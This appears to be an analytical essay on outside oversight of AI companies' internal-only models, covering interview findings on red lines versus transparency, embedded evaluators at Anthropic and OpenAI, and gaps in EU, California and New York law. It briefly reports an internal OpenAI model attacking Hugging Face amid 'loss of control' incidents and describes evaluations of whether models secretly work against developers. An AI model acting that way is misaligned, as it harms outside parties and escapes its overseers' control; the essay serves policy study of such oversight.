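The third is timing. Participant 10 worried that red lines set early would hold back beneficial work and that those set late would be useless. Participant 4 expected AI to reach some of the thresholds we might set today without much happening, making them look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A ban in 2025 on models that contribute meaningfully to AI research would arguably cover products now on general sale, which supports Participant 4's view. But METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, so crossing that line may have mattered.

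Participant 8, a former frontier company employee, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule can't account for circumstances, but everyone can see what it is, and a company can't easily argue its way out of it.

### What they wanted instead

Field and colleagues write in their abstract that "almost all" participants favoured measures based on transparency, but in their results they count five who clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. As with secrecy and power concentration, the abstract makes the stronger claim, but this time both statements could be true. Someone who wanted both reporting requirements and red lines would favour transparency without being one of the five. The interviewer had no prepared question about transparency, and the five often brought it up themselves, so others may have agreed with them. Still, the paper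 gives no count that supports "almost all".

The most common proposals were:

- mandatory reporting on how far companies have automated AI research
- more visibility into internal deployment
- meaningful human oversight

The last of these is not really a form of transparency, since a company's staff could supervise its models closely and tell nobody outside. The first two would give outsiders information they now lack. Participant 25, who works at a nonprofit, preferred "mandatory reporting and monitoring" to hard limits because people could then make informed decisions as the technology developed.

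Transparency largely avoids the timing problem, because requiring a report on something that turns out to be harmless is much less burdensome than banning it. The other two problems remain, because a reporting law has to define which models and uses companies must report, and someone has to check that the reports are true.

### What experts supported in 2023

Support for outside checks predates the 2025 interviews. *New Survey* reports a 2023 study by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They sent 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom responded. All but one of the statements had majority support.

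98% agreed that companies should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models. The statement that outside scrutiny should increase with a model's capabilities came 17th in average agreement. Two statements further down the list are more relevant to internal models:

- Companies should give independent researchers access to *deployed* models (38th).
- Companies should treat internal deployments similarly to external ones, and assess the risks beforehand (45th).

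Experts on average agreed even with these, so a low rank doesn't mean they opposed them. But the near-unanimous support was for audits "before deploying", and a company that never releases a model may never reach that point.

The experts also supported a statement close to a red line, that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities." It ranked 16th. They did not have to specify which capabilities would qualify, and Participant 24's argument suggests that they would find it harder to agree on that.

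Respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 compared with 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and those who work on safety at a company are probably more sympathetic to such practices than their coworkers. The result therefore doesn't show that company employees in general wanted more scrutiny.

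### Testing by invitation

For several years, companies have let some outsiders test models before release. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment. Government bodies also test models by agreement with the companies. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, works with METR.

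These arrangements can include models that are not for sale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR gave each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Hiring an auditor is a much smaller commitment than giving one employee-like access.

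#### Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

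Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is developing AI gives some idea of what readers can expect from the embedded programme. Anthropic says the two were separate, but both involved access to internal data and a right to redact. The study was heavily redacted, but METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

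Even so, the study gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. The Indian Express reports that METR identified an unreleased model from 2022, in addition to Anthropic's three recent unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also questioned one of the company's judgements. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public risk report alone would have provided much less basis for that view.

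#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms at both companies and includes details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

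| Evaluator | Company | Task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks from models and company practices | Anthropic can redact some information |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | It needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
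| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

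Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

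OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, especially as nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord but doesn't meet Altman's earlier pledge. Based on the published terms, he seems right on both points.

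Access to Slack would help assessors find problems they hadn't thought to ask about. But the limits on publication matter more to anyone who wants to know how far OpenAI's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Transluce's six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December, includes at least one internal-only model, but the public won't learn from Transluce how that model performed. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, and Transluce will say what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

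### How far the law reaches

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, examines whether EU and US laws and proposals, as of January 2026, also cover models that companies use only internally.

#### European Union

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act mostly concerns products that companies place on the market, so its application to internal models depends on a chain of definitions:

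1. A company "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for its own use (Article 3(11)).
2. If the company builds a general-purpose model into that system, the model should count as placed on the market (Recital 97).
3. A model that counts as placed on the market falls under the Act, even if no customer can use it.

The EU AI Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)). Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify for this exemption. They also say that key boundaries remain untested.

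Even if the Act applies, it isn't clear how much regulators would learn. A code of practice published in July 2025 tells companies that sign it how to comply. It requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for internal-only systems, regulators mainly get reports of serious incidents and a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This seems inconsistent with the second step above, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company would seem to owe regulators the detailed report too.

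#### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, addresses internal use explicitly. Large frontier developers must:

- publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally
- review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company
- send regulators a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use every quarter
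- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state every two years. Unlike SB 53, it does not protect whistleblowers.

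These laws provide some of the visibility that interviewees wanted, but mainly to officials. A developer must publish a transparency report about a model only when it makes that model available to a third party. The quarterly summaries are about catastrophic risk, so a company could presumably write one without saying how much of its research is now done by AI.

The two laws also have the difficulties that interviewees saw in red lines. Neither defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees who use a model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. Because regulators receive summaries and not the underlying data, they can't independently check what a company says about its internal models.

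Quarterly reports can also come too late. Anthropic used Mythos for about two months before announcing it. A company that started using such a model just after sending one summary could announce it before the next was due. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 between summaries.

### Needing information to ask for information

Kwon and Casper's most serious criticism is that oversight of internal models can be circular. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before it demands information, checks it, and punishes violations. But whether the law applies to an internal model can depend on how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do, and how staff use it. The company has these facts, and the regulator may have no right to demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

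They see this problem most clearly in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would have to know whom to ask. Its main penalty is a ban on releasing a model without complying, which wouldn't deter a company that doesn't plan to release it. Such a company could use a very capable system for years without officials finding out, unless an employee told them.

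Regulators already know who the leading companies are and could write to all of them, but knowing what to ask for is much harder. New York's register will show which companies develop frontier models, but not which models those companies use internally or how good they are. Voluntary access may help here. Since METR published its study, anyone with the power to demand documents from Anthropic has been able to ask about Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 by name.

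Without access, officials mostly learn about internal models when something goes wrong. The public found out about OpenAI's internal research model because it attacked Hugging Face. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Incident reports can alert regulators to such cases sooner, but they reveal little about how a company normally uses its models.

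Employees can fill some of the gap if they feel free to talk. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who only uses an internal model and notices something worrying. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of those two employees said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

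Kwon and Casper suggest several ways to break the circle. A law could apply to any system that does important work for a company or has access to sensitive infrastructure, even if the company calls it research. Or it could apply once a company has used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. The first rule is closer to the risk, but regulators would have to trust companies' descriptions. The second is easier to check but could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Participant 24 described the same trade-off for red lines.

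### The case against wider access

Companies' main objection to outside access is that information leaks. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave a safety reason as well as a commercial one for the redactions to METR's study. He argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

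This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against letting outsiders see it in confidence. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in other high-stakes industries verify confidential information without making it public. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans and results. METR's terms at Anthropic follow a similar principle. But the public has to trust the inspector, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a training method or the company's reputation.

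Wider access also gives spies and thieves more people to target. Six METR staff add only about 0.1% to Anthropic's workforce of 5,300, though they add a larger percentage to the smaller group who can see the most sensitive material. Withholding the model architecture from them reduces the harm a leak could do. The risk would grow if every company invited several teams and several governments demanded the same access. Kwon and Casper note that companies already have competitive reasons to put speed ahead of security, so evaluators are not the only security risk.

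Someone also has to pay outside evaluators, who could earn far more at the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce and METR avoid this conflict by refusing payment, but they can't evaluate every company for free unless someone else funds them.

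Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Whether access delays research depends on what evaluators are allowed to do. Under the terms announced so far, they can observe and publish but have no power to stop a training run or a release. A law requiring their approval first could delay harmless work, and Kwon and Casper warn that overly broad rules could discourage useful experiments. Reporting requirements would cause much less delay, which may be part of their appeal to researchers who think fixed limits would come at the wrong time.

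An evaluator's presence may also reassure people more than it should. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings where researchers tested the model. Embedded evaluators can partly address this problem by examining records of how a model behaves in the company's everyday work, if the company gives them access.
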